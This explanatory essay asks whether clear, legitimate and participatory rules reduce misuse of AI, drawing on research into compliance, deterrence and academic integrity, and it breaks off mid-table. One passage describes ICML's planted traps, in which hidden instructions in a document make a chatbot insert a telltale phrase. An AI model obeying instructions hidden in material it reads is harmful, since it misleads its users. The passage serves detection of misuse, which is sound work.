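# Do clear, legitimate usage rules reduce misuse of AI systems?

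## What counts as misuse, and how a rule could prevent it

Misuse of an AI system is any use that breaks a rule set by the company that offers the system, by an institution such as a university or an employer, or by law. Examples include a student having a chatbot write an essay for a course that forbids it and a criminal having the same chatbot write phishing emails.

Anyone who runs a course, a conference, a workplace or an AI product has to decide how much to rely on rules alone. Writing a rule takes very little effort or money. If people follow it because they understand it and think it fair, nobody needs to buy detection software, supervise exams or close accounts. If they don't, the rule mostly burdens honest people, who give up a useful tool while others keep using it.

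Whether a rule can prevent misuse depends largely on who is breaking it. Some people do not know the rule or have misread it. Others know it well but are tempted to break it, usually because they are short of time and a chatbot is easy to reach. When an ordinary student, reviewer or employee uses AI where it is forbidden, for either reason, it is usually called unauthorized use. Deliberate bad actors set out to cause harm or commit a crime and choose AI as a tool for it.

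People often break the same rule for different reasons, some because they don't understand it and others because they are tempted to. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, asked reviewers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, whether any of their AI use had been inappropriate. Among those who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use, some blamed the reviewing load and others said they could not tell what was allowed. The two excuses are hard to separate, because a tired reviewer has a reason to interpret a vague rule leniently.

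### The rules in play

Many university teachers set their own rules, some permitting AI with a citation and others banning it, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*. A student can therefore face opposite rules in different classes.

Academic conferences and journals disagree just as much about whether reviewers may use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) compiles the rules at leading venues as of September 30, 2026. *Contemporary Accounting Research* prohibits generative AI even for polishing the language of a finished report. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft and edit with AI if they check the facts. Several journals object mainly to uploading manuscripts, which are confidential during review. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, instead requires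 disclosure and rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without saying so.

Employers have their own policies on which AI tools staff may use or what data they may enter, and employees often ignore them. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organization's policy.

The rules with the widest reach are providers' acceptable-use policies, which list the uses a provider forbids. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, read the policies of 30 developers line by line and found 127 distinct prohibitions. The survey is out of date, since it was done in spring 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were the leading models, but it still shows how such policies work.

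All 30 developers banned illegal content, but their other prohibitions varied. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and child sexual abuse material in 21. Only seven developers named weapons and only four named plagiarism, so a student who handed in a chatbot's essay in 2024 usually broke the teacher's rule without breaking an explicit rule of the provider's. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had the shortest, with six.

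A provider makes its list of prohibited uses binding by writing it into the terms of service or the model's license. It can then slow down or close the account of a user who breaks the terms. This works poorly for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them without the provider seeing how they are used. Klyman adds that courts may find that copyright doesn't protect models, which would undermine the license as well. Developers of open models nonetheless listed more prohibitions on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 against 20). One explanation Klyman offers is that developers lose little by adding prohibitions that nobody can enforce. Such restrictions are still in use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists them for Llama 4, Gemma and DeepSeek, with penalties ranging from restricted use to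 termination.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a current example, took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, which tracks changes to the document. It covers everyone who submits anything to Anthropic's models, including through another company's product that runs on Claude. The forbidden uses range from biological weapons and malware to spam, and penalties range from a warning to loss of access. The policy also forbids submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution." OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, likewise forbid "academic dishonesty," and OpenAI lets users appeal penalties. A student who breaks a course ban on AI can therefore also break a contract with the provider. But the provider usually cannot tell from a conversation what the teacher allowed, so in practice enforcement of this rule depends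 on the university.

### Clear, legitimate and participatory rules

A rule is clear if the people who must follow it can tell what it permits. Compliance researchers call a rule legitimate if those people believe that its maker has the right to set it and that they ought to obey it. A rule is participatory if they helped write it, voted on it or chose it. A rule can have any one of these properties without the others, so improving one may not improve the others.

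Anthropic's rule on law-enforcement use once had so many exceptions for back-office tools that users sometimes could not work out what it allowed. In its *Usage policy update*, the company announced simpler wording and said that what it permitted and prohibited had not changed. This made the rule clearer but gave users no more say in it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of five providers and found Google's much harder to analyze than Anthropic's because they were more widely scattered. If people who study such documents struggle with them, casual users probably will too. Klyman expected accidental misuse because people use several models, each with its own policy, and cannot keep track of them all.

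People can understand a rule without agreeing with it. A referee can fully understand the ban at *Contemporary Accounting Research*, for example, and still think it silly to forbid help with grammar. People can also see a rule as legitimate without having voted on it, as when a student accepts a teacher's right to ban chatbots from an exam.

Participation does not guarantee clear rules either. ICML's organizers drew on two surveys of reviewers before writing their 2026 rules, and they asked each reviewer which of two policies they preferred. Kim and colleagues found that some reviewers still reported not knowing whether a particular use was allowed.

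Klyman also writes about legitimacy, but in the sense of whether companies deserve the authority to set rules, rather than whether users believe they have it. Klyman objects that developers write their policies without input from users, and that no democratic process chose technology companies to decide what AI may produce. Surveys would be needed to learn what users believe, and a user who has never thought about democratic mandates may be content to obey. The closest thing to participation that Klyman found was a survey of Americans whose answers were used to train an Anthropic model, but it covered how the model should behave, not what users may do.

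### A simple model of rule-breaking

A little arithmetic helps to show where these properties could make a difference. Suppose that a person breaks a rule when

**b > c + m + p·s**

Here b is the benefit of breaking the rule, c is the effort it takes, and m covers guilt and the disapproval of others. The person's own estimate of the chance of being caught is p, which may be far from the true chance. The size of the sanction is s, so p·s is the penalty the person expects.

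Suppose a student gains b = 10 from having a chatbot write an essay. The effort is c = 1, the moral and social burden is m = 4, the chance of being caught is p = 0.05 and the sanction is s = 60. The total burden is 1 + 4 + 0.05 × 60 = 8, which is less than 10, so the student breaks the rule. The student complies if m rises to 7, which brings the total to 11, or if m stays at 4 and p rises to 0.15, which brings it to 14. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

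Small changes can be enough near the threshold. If nothing else changes, the student stops once m passes 6 or p passes about 0.083. If only the punishment changed, it would have to rise from 60 to more than 100, because the student multiplies it by a small chance of being caught.

The model also shows which term each of a rule-maker's strategies changes. Supervision and detection raise p, punishment raises s, and technical obstacles raise c. Legitimacy should raise m, since breaking a rule feels worse to someone who thinks it deserves obedience. Participation might too, if having a say makes people regard a rule as their own. Clarity has to come first, because a student who has never heard of the rule feels no guilt and expects no penalty, so the only cost is the effort, 1. Once the student knows the rule, the cost is 8. A clear announcement therefore stops anyone whose benefit lies between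 1 and 8, but not the student with a benefit of 10.

A deliberate bad actor, such as a fraudster, may expect a benefit of 100 and feel no guilt at all. In that case m is zero, so a rule that works only through m would not deter them.

People facing a deadline do not actually calculate these terms, and the terms may not be independent. For example, intrusive surveillance could raise p but lower m if people come to resent the rule. Still, the model makes it easier to say what an experiment changed.

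The expected penalty is close to zero in at least one real setting, Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identified 60 submissions with a payment decision in which the worker had used ChatGPT although the study's instructions prohibited AI. The researchers who ran those studies paid for all 60. Yet workers used ChatGPT in only 1% of all the submissions examined. A routine questionnaire may offer little reason to consult a chatbot, and Sehgal and colleagues usually did not know whether a study had a rule about AI, so the low rate does not show that conscience held workers back.

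### How to measure misuse

Testing any of this requires counting how often people break the rule. There are several ways to do this, and their results can differ greatly.

The easiest way to measure misuse is to ask people about it, but people conceal what they are ashamed of. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of the students who answered a survey admitted cheating with AI, but only one of the 15 students offered an interview on the subject accepted. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, note that self-reported estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, and the answers were about 30 points apart. KQED pointed out that students may be hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's,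 or both. The bias may reverse in workplaces where the boss wants to see people using AI, a possibility that came up when Imas discussed the study on Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*.

A list experiment lets people report sensitive behavior without admitting to it directly. Researchers show half the respondents a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus the sensitive one, and ask only how many are true. If the averages are 1.50 and 1.64, the sensitive statement is true of about 14% of people. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much cheating with AI as direct questions revealed. The method made little difference on Prolific. When Sehgal and colleagues asked participants directly whether they had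 ever used AI on a study, 11% said yes. The list estimate was 14%, and chance could explain the gap.

Sehgal and colleagues then examined chat histories donated by 408 weekly ChatGPT users and found that 68% had consulted it for a study at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If those workers resembled the donors, about 43% of the whole survey sample should have said yes, even if nobody else had ever used it for a study. Part of this large gap may be due to forgetfulness or error, since the donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each and misclassifying just one could make an abstainer count as a user. All these figures include AI use that the study allowed, so none is strictly a rate of misuse.

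AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text, do not depend on the writer's honesty. They now rarely flag English text written without any AI help, so the old fear that they will accuse innocent writers is largely out of date for such text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports false-positive rates near zero when leading language models do the detecting, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays written before ChatGPT.

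The main weakness of AI detectors now is text that mixes human and AI writing. Some benchmarks count a human draft as AI prose after an edit that changed 2% of the words, while Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" only above a threshold. When the admissions study counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false-positive rate on essays rose tenfold. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles. Detectors also cannot show whether the rule allowed the help, and there is no text to check when someone uses a chatbot to pick an answer from a list.

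Planted traps come closer to detecting misuse directly. An organizer hides an instruction in a document that makes a chatbot reading the file insert a telltale phrase into its answer. Finding the phrase is strong evidence of AI use, but the trap misses people who use a chatbot without uploading the file or who rewrite its output. At ICML 2026, a trap flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under a total ban on AI, while 22.5% of the reviewers who answered an anonymous survey about the ban admitted breaking it. The first figure is a share of reviews and the second is a share of people, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

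Finally, providers can count the accounts they ban. The count rises when misuse grows, but also when detection improves, and one person can open several accounts, which is common enough that Anthropic explicitly forbids it. A low count is weak evidence that misuse is rare. When Klyman wrote, Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

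## The case for rules that people understand and accept

Many scholars of academic integrity and legal compliance think that rules can prevent most misuse by ordinary people, if those people understand and accept them. On this view, the typical student who breaks a rule on AI has misread it or is panicking about a deadline, and would rather have done the work honestly. People also obey many rules when nobody is watching, so fear of punishment can't be the main reason they obey. An institution that puts its money into catching people is therefore relying on a weak motive, and may damage stronger ones.

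This is a view about students, reviewers and employees, not about fraudsters.

### Confusion and pressure

Interviews with students give some support to this picture of the ordinary rule-breaker. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone's using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it*, interviewed 23 students who used AI at a large public US university. One student called the differing rules across classes a mess. Another checked the syllabus but misread it, then withdrew from the course after learning that the instructor was sending AI users to academic review. A doctoral student who also taught a class did not know the policy and had copied the AI section from another syllabus.

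A clear rule would prevent honest mistakes like these and remove the excuse that a vague rule gives someone in a hurry. *Participatory, not Punitive* (Seki, Vijay and Kotturi, 2026), a paper presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, describes a graduate design course whose policy let students "use AI lightly." One student reread the policy and still wondered what light use meant. Students could have asked the teacher, but they worried that asking about the rules would sound like a confession.

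The students Fu and colleagues interviewed proposed that teachers give examples of acceptable and unacceptable AI use for every assignment. One suggested a short quiz to check that everyone had understood the rules.

Examples and quizzes do little for a student who knows the rule but has run out of time. One student told Fu and colleagues about uploading homework to ChatGPT ten minutes before it was due. Others said they set limits for themselves and abandoned them in exam season. People who favor clear rules that people accept reply that institutions create much of the pressure and can reduce it, for example by spreading out deadlines. Several students said they would use AI more for learning if they were less rushed.

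All of this evidence comes from students, and people who have broken a rule have a motive to blame the wording or the deadline. Donald McCabe, who surveyed students about cheating for more than two decades, most often heard that the professor had not made the rules clear and that the student had to get an A. He took both explanations seriously but also noticed that cheaters tend to put some of the blame on their teachers.

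### A felt duty to obey

Clarity alone does not make people feel they ought to follow a rule. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, reports the founding research on what does.

According to *Understanding Legal Compliance*, Hamilton's (1991) review of the book, Tyler interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, for about 25 minutes each, and interviewed a random 804 of them again a year later. This panel study, which followed the same people over time, let Tyler see whether their views of the law changed after they had dealt with the police or the courts. For that part of the analysis, Tyler used only people who had a personal stake in the encounter, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second.

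Tyler then compared three possible influences on how far people complied with everyday laws: how likely they thought they were to be caught and punished, whether they thought the forbidden conduct was wrong, and whether they felt obliged to obey the authorities (legitimacy). *Obeying the Law in America* reports that personal morality had the strongest influence, followed by legitimacy and then the risk of punishment.

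Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can do more to change it than they can to change people's morals. A university will struggle to persuade students that asking a chatbot for an outline is wrong, but it can change how it makes its rules and handles accusations. Tyler found that whether people see an authority as legitimate depends heavily on whether they think its procedures are fair. People want a chance to give their side, consistent decisions based on facts, respectful treatment, and authorities who consider their needs and deal with them honestly. Researchers call this kind of fairness procedural justice.

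Tyler's best example comes from a Chicago traffic court, where judges commonly dismissed the cases of drivers who turned up in person, on the theory that the trip to court was punishment enough. The drivers paid no fine and had no record, but they were still angry. They had brought evidence and wanted someone to hear it. If students react like those drivers, a university that drops a weak AI accusation without a hearing may still leave the student resentful.

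In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich (2023) treat trust in the authorities and a felt obligation to obey them as parts of legitimacy. They also warn that threats can weaken people's own commitment to rules, so enforcement may do hidden harm even where it deters people.

The Chicago study cannot support this whole argument by itself. Tyler measured compliance by asking people about it over the telephone. Hamilton found the argument powerful but cautioned that the panel results most needed replication, and that Tyler's causal models were theories that fit the data, which other models might fit equally well. For instance, people who rarely break the law might find it easier to think well of the police.

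The ranking also doesn't show that enforcement matters little. Tyler cites a review of research on American drug use in which people's estimates of their chances of being caught and punished explained only about 5% of the variation in use. But everyone in these studies lived in a country with police and courts. The studies compared people who perceived somewhat more risk with people who perceived somewhat less, so they can't show how people would behave if nobody enforced the law.

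A teacher's AI rule also doesn't start with the standing of a law. Tyler reports that almost all Americans agreed they should obey the law even when they think it is wrong, yet many saw nothing immoral in copying software or parking illegally. Having a chatbot fix one's grammar probably looks more like copying software than like theft. If so, rule-makers would have to rely on legitimacy, with little help from conscience. Researchers have since tested procedural justice in many other settings.

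### Pledges and peers

Even a student who accepts a rule may not be thinking about it when it applies. Students told Fu and colleagues that they zone out when teachers go over AI policies, and that they skip the wording because it is so generic. They may have heard the rule only once, ten weeks before the essay is due.

A pledge is supposed to make people think about a rule when they are most tempted to break it. For example, a student might have to type "I did not use AI on this assignment" when handing it in. A student who had used a chatbot would then have to lie, and could no longer quietly avoid the question of whether this was cheating. Researchers have tested in many trials whether pledges work this way.

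Many American colleges include a pledge in an honor code, usually along with unsupervised exams, student-run hearings and a duty to report cheating. In *Academic dishonesty* (1993), McCabe and Linda Treviño developed the main theory of how such codes work. They argued that the text of a code matters less than the culture around it. In their survey, students' own cheating was more strongly related to how much they thought their peers cheated than to anything else the researchers measured.

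Peers might matter so much because a student who believes that everyone else is cheating concludes that cheating is normal and that honest work means a worse grade. But if classmates take pride in running an honest college, a student who cheats risks losing their respect. McCabe and Treviño later studied written comments from more than 1,700 students at 31 colleges with Kenneth Butterfield. They found that students under honor codes felt the same pressures as everyone else but were less likely to use them to justify cheating.

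Surveys can't establish that peers cause any of this, though. Cheaters may seek out friends who cheat, or persuade themselves that everyone does it. McCabe, who was an undergraduate under Princeton's honor code in the early 1960s, thought that fear of expulsion probably kept many students there honest. An honor code backed by a credible threat is a poor example of a rule that works by consent alone.

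Peer culture can strengthen or weaken a rule. Fu and colleagues interviewed a student who played on a hockey team whose members were wary of AI, because a player caught misusing it would hurt the whole team. Other students had started using AI because their friends did, even in classes whose teachers disapproved. They rarely discussed it openly, and one student had watched classmates turn their screens down to minimum brightness before opening ChatGPT.

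Discussing cheating openly could help if students overestimate how much their classmates cheat, because it would undermine the excuse that everyone does it. If their estimates are right, the discussion would confirm the excuse.

### Having a say in the rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a resource anyone could overuse, such as a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that most of the long-lasting communities let the people bound by the rules take part in changing them. Most also used graduated sanctions, with small penalties for first or minor offenses and larger ones for repeated or serious offenses.

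Ostrom's work supports jointly written rules, but it isn't an argument against enforcement. Members of the communities she studied watched one another or employed guards who answered to them. Monitoring is harder in a classroom, where students can't see whether a classmate's essay came from a chatbot the way farmers can see whether a neighbor is taking water out of turn. A class also lasts only a few months.

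Letting people help write the rules that bind them should make the rules better, because they know things about their own situation that the rule-maker doesn't. It should also make them feel that the rules are theirs, and so more reluctant to break them. Gary Pavela, an authority on academic ethics quoted in Faculty Focus' *Building a Culture of Academic Integrity*, recommends involving students in creating the rules to bring discussions of integrity to life.

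Seki and colleagues tried this for AI at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. In the spring of 2025, eight graduate students attended three workshops run by two fellow students, without faculty present. They drafted 40 recommendations, which the researchers condensed to ten. The students also illustrated the recommendations in a booklet that circulated on campus. Two more students gave interviews, partly so that the project would include people with doubts about AI.

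Students in the workshops revealed things that a teacher would have had trouble learning. Many courses required them to hand in complete chat logs to document their AI use. One student had relied on ChatGPT for 80 to 90% of some assignments and was afraid to cite it all because that would show how little of the work was their own. Another got around the requirement to cite AI by telling the AI to cite itself. The group proposed replacing the logs with two or three sentences on how and why the student had used AI. It also wanted teachers to disclose their own use of AI in grading and preparing classes, which is close to what Tyler would call neutrality.

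It is less clear that these rules would be better. One student objected that chat logs at least make dishonesty harder, which seems right because a short summary is easy to fake. The students also argued about how much of an assignment AI should be allowed to produce. One wanted a limit of 30%, others preferred 50%, and two thought the percentage didn't matter if the ideas were the student's own. They settled on 50%. When they tried out their rules in a design exercise, one participant found the limit too rigid, and the group never worked out how to measure it.

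Some students interviewed by Fu and colleagues likewise wanted each class to write its AI policy together, including the reasons for it. They thought bans would make people anxious and lead them to hide their AI use even more. But students in the same interviews asked for more in-person quizzes and exams. Those would limit misuse whether or not anyone accepted the rules, so at least some students did not expect shared rules to be enough.

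In *The Opposite of Cheating* (2025), academic integrity scholars Tricia Bertram Gallant and David Rettinger urge teachers to talk with students about integrity, design courses in which honest work seems worth doing, and treat cheating as a chance to teach.

None of these people measured whether jointly written rules reduce misuse. Seki and colleagues suggest that participation may make violations less likely, but they did not count violations, and their workshops left out penalties. Some participants said they had become more thoughtful about using AI, but they were paid volunteers who had just spent 11 hours on the subject.

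### How punishment can backfire

Well-known evidence that punishment can make things worse comes from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private centers where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. Some parents came late, so a teacher had to stay with the child, but the contract did not mention any penalty for lateness.

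For four weeks in early 1998, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centers then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, a little under three dollars at the time, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four centers changed nothing. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, but it was more than half a babysitter's hourly pay. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

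Average late pickups per center per week, calculated from the counts that Gneezy and Rustichini published, were as follows:

| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First weeks of the fine (5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After its removal (17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not come back down when the fine ended.

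One explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. Before the fine, they thought the teacher who waited was doing them a favor, and they were ashamed to abuse it. Once there was a charge, they saw the wait as a service they could buy as much of as they liked. In this explanation, the fine raised the expected penalty, p·s, in the inequality b > c + m + p·s by 10 shekels, but reduced guilt, m, by more than that.

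The researchers' other explanation is that the fine lowered the penalty parents expected. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the center might have expelled their child. The small fine suggested that the manager would do nothing worse. This easily explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents still believed that the manager was lenient. To explain the same fact through guilt, Gneezy and Rustichini had to assume that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price. They could not rule out either explanation.

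The difference matters when the study is used to argue against punishing misuse of AI. If the fine removed parents' guilt about being late, penalties are risky in general. If parents learned from the fine that the manager was lenient, the mistake was to announce such a mild penalty, and a harsher one might have worked. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

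Something similar can happen in a classroom. One student told Seki and colleagues about pasting an AI-written answer into a class discussion, against the course's rules, on a day when the student "just wasn't feeling it." The teacher noticed and gave the post 80% instead of 100%. The student had expected to be caught and had decided to accept the loss, which was small for a post that took no work.

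Still, this was one small fine for a minor offense in one city. The parents also knew that the teacher would notice if they were late, whereas a student who uses a chatbot often has a good chance of escaping detection and may face a far heavier penalty if caught. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in online surveys and got the opposite result. Fines reduced how late people expected to be, and did not change their moral view of lateness in the way the guilt explanation requires. But what people say about an imaginary day-care center may differ from what they would do at a real one.

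*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes a fine for parents who picked up their children late in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. The town introduced the fine at its 32 children's centers in January 2013, after a working group that included parents and staff had spent a year designing the scheme. It justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. Late pickups fell by about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

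The town's results fit the case for participation well, but it changed several things at once. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, up to 10 euros for every quarter of an hour, and the town could exclude the children of persistent offenders. There was no comparison group. Deschamps and Pénin also had to estimate the 2012 total from the 11 centers with usable records, and lateness rose at three of those in early 2013. The overall fall in lateness could be due to the consultation or to the tougher penalty, but it does show that fines don't always backfire.

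### What the view predicts

People who favor deterrence also want clear rules, so if misuse falls after a teacher explains a rule better, the result is consistent with both deterrence and the view that people follow rules they understand and accept.

The two explanations predict different results when the chance of being caught and the penalty stay the same. Suppose two classes have the same ban on AI, enforced in the same way, but one class helped write it and the other received it from the dean. The class that helped should break the ban less often if acceptance matters, and just as often if only expected penalties and obstacles matter. Researchers would have to assign classes at random, because students who volunteer for a ban may be the ones who would have obeyed it anyway.

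The two sides also disagree about rules that nobody enforces. Where violations are almost impossible to detect, someone who thinks deterrence explains compliance should expect people to break a rule whenever doing so is easy and useful, while someone who thinks legitimacy explains it should expect many people to keep following the rule, even after an inspector or monitoring software is gone. Only those who think punishment can weaken people's sense of obligation should expect a new penalty to increase misuse among people who had been obeying willingly.

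## The case for detection and punishment, and for making misuse difficult

People who doubt that acceptance of the rules is enough to prevent misuse tend to propose one of two remedies. Some want to catch and punish more violators, so that breaking a rule isn't worth the risk. Others want to change the exam, the task or the AI system so that the rule is hard to break. The two remedies often go together, since a supervised exam makes cheating both riskier and harder, but they rest on different theories and fail in different ways.

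### Crime as a choice

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out the standard theory of deterrence. The essay, which first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to get more out of it than out of spending the same time and resources on something else. If Y is what the offender gains, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the chance of conviction and U measures how much a person values a given amount, the expected value of the offense is

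**p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)**

The first part covers the case in which the offender is punished, and the second covers the case in which the offender escapes punishment. The inequality b > c + m + p·s is a simplified version that leaves out attitudes to risk and has separate terms for effort and guilt.

In this theory, criminals have the same basic motivation as other people but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. On this view, chatbots could increase cheating without any decline in students' morals, simply because an essay that used to take a weekend now takes a few minutes. Becker also made room for conscience. His model includes a person's willingness to break the law, and he allowed that education might make people more law-abiding.

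Becker's main question was how much enforcement is worth paying for. He added up the harm from offenses and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing offenders, and looked for the policy with the smallest total. Catching people is expensive, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. If offenders cared only about the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment, the cheapest policy would be to catch hardly anyone and punish those few very severely.

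A university that expels one student a year for using AI, as an example to others, is following roughly this policy. Becker saw two reasons it might not work well. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, much as a teacher may not report a student who would face expulsion. Offenders also seem to respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment. In Becker's theory, this means offenders like risk, because someone who dislikes risk would fear a small chance of a large loss more than a large chance of a small one.

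### Getting caught matters more than the sentence

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviewed the evidence on certainty and severity and singled out five studies of imprisonment as convincing.

Three of the studies found no clear benefit from harsher penalties. In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer, with no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed when people turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. A national survey suggests that young men do notice this change, because their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the adult age. But the survey gave no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

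California's "three strikes" law, which threatens 25 years or more in prison for a third conviction, did somewhat better. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, but the long sentences probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. In the remaining study, a randomized trial of ways to make people pay court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail had a substantial effect, and people who didn't pay could be fairly sure of going.

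Nagin infers that some punishment deters people but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. He also thinks that the certainty of being caught matters more than what happens to offenders afterward. One explanation is that much of the penalty comes from friends, family and employers, who may think worse of someone after an arrest whatever the court decides.

Doubling the chance of getting caught raises the expected penalty more than doubling the formal penalty does, because the sanction s includes a social cost k as well as the formal penalty f. If k = 40, f = 20 and p = 0.05, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 60 = 3. Doubling f raises it to 4, while doubling p raises it to 6.

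None of the five studies involved cheating in courses or peer review. But if students respond the same way, a university would deter more misuse by checking more essays than by threatening expulsion. The penalty still has to be unpleasant, as Nagin points out. The day-care fine in Haifa was too small to stop parents from coming late.

### Fairness to people who obey

Supporters of enforcement also argue that an unenforced rule is unfair to those who follow it. At ICML 2026, reviewers who followed the total ban on AI spent time that others saved by breaking it.

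The loss is worse where people compete. A teacher might ban chatbots, never check, and give an A to the best 20 of 100 essays. If ten students use a chatbot to get into that group, up to ten honest students lose an A because they obeyed the ban. Enforcement could therefore help keep people who are willing to follow the rules doing so, as well as deter those who aren't.

But enforcement can punish innocent people. In his Nobel lecture, Becker said that the state should take this risk into account. False accusations harm the accused and weaken deterrence, because obeying the rule no longer guarantees safety. If rule-breakers are punished with probability p, honest people with probability q, and the punishment has severity s, then breaking the rule raises the expected punishment by (p − q)·s instead of p·s.

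The student who stood to gain 10 from a chatbot essay stayed honest when the chance of getting caught was 15%, because the total burden of cheating was then 14. If the student believes that honest writers face a 7% risk of being wrongly punished, that burden drops to 9.8, which is less than the gain, and the student cheats.

Current detectors make far fewer mistakes than that on human-written English prose. But students act on the risk they perceive, and rumors may inflate it. Resentment could lower m as well, if Tyler is right that people feel less bound by authorities they consider unfair. Supporters of deterrence can answer that universities should demand better evidence, hold proper hearings and keep penalties moderate. Nagin's findings suggest that moderate penalties would deter almost as well as severe ones.

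### Changing the opportunity

Speed bumps slow drivers down without changing what they think about speeding. The criminologist Ronald Clarke used this example in *Situational crime prevention* (1980) to describe an approach that changes the setting in which people offend rather than their motives.

The idea came partly from research at the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Researchers there found that whether boys ran away from probation hostels and training schools depended more on how the institution was run than on the boys' personalities or backgrounds. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, a later collection of case studies, Clarke (1997) explains why the same might hold for everyday crime. A crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to protect that target. Removing the opportunity can therefore prevent the crime without reforming the offender.

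Clarke's examples include successes against crimes that look too deeply motivated to prevent this way. Baggage screening virtually eliminated aircraft hijackings, and obscene phone calls seem to have fallen substantially in New Jersey after Caller ID threatened the callers' anonymity. Clarke reports that studies have generally found rather little of the displacement critics expected, in which offenders simply move elsewhere.

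He also insists that each measure fit a specific offense. In one British city, burglars who wanted cash or jewelry mostly walked to older houses near the center, while those who wanted televisions drove to newer suburbs, so the police needed different measures for each group. AI misuse is at least as varied. A supervised exam prevents a student from handing in a chatbot's essay but doesn't stop a reviewer from uploading a confidential manuscript to one.

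Clear rules are also part of this approach. *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a chart of methods that include steering locks and baggage screening, lists setting rules as one way to remove excuses.

### Designing out AI misuse

The most familiar design measure against AI misuse is the supervised exam, and Princeton and Stanford have returned to proctoring. A proctor raises both c and p in the inequality. Oral exams don't stop students from using a chatbot beforehand, but they lower b, because students who can't explain a paper gain little from having a chatbot write it. Smaller obstacles, such as disabling copy and paste in an online survey, raise c slightly.

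Another option is to allow any tool and judge only the quality of what people hand in, so that there is no violation to detect. This suits an employer who wants working software, but it suits a writing course poorly, because the teacher wants the student to learn to write and the essay is only evidence of that. It also doesn't protect confidential material, since a reviewer may produce an excellent report by uploading a manuscript that the journal promised to keep private.

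Unlike teachers and employers, providers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or limit a risky capability to users whose identity and purpose they have verified. These measures make misuse harder for criminals too.

### Prohibiting the person or the model

A rule against cheating can be given to the user, who may ignore it, or to the model, which may then refuse to help. The main evidence that this choice matters is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 13 experiments published in *Nature*.

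The first main experiment randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. Each person saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned as many cents as the numbers they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting a six every time paid 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others gave the job to a simple program:

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
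|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Rules | Specified what the program should report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Training examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest dataset | about 50% |
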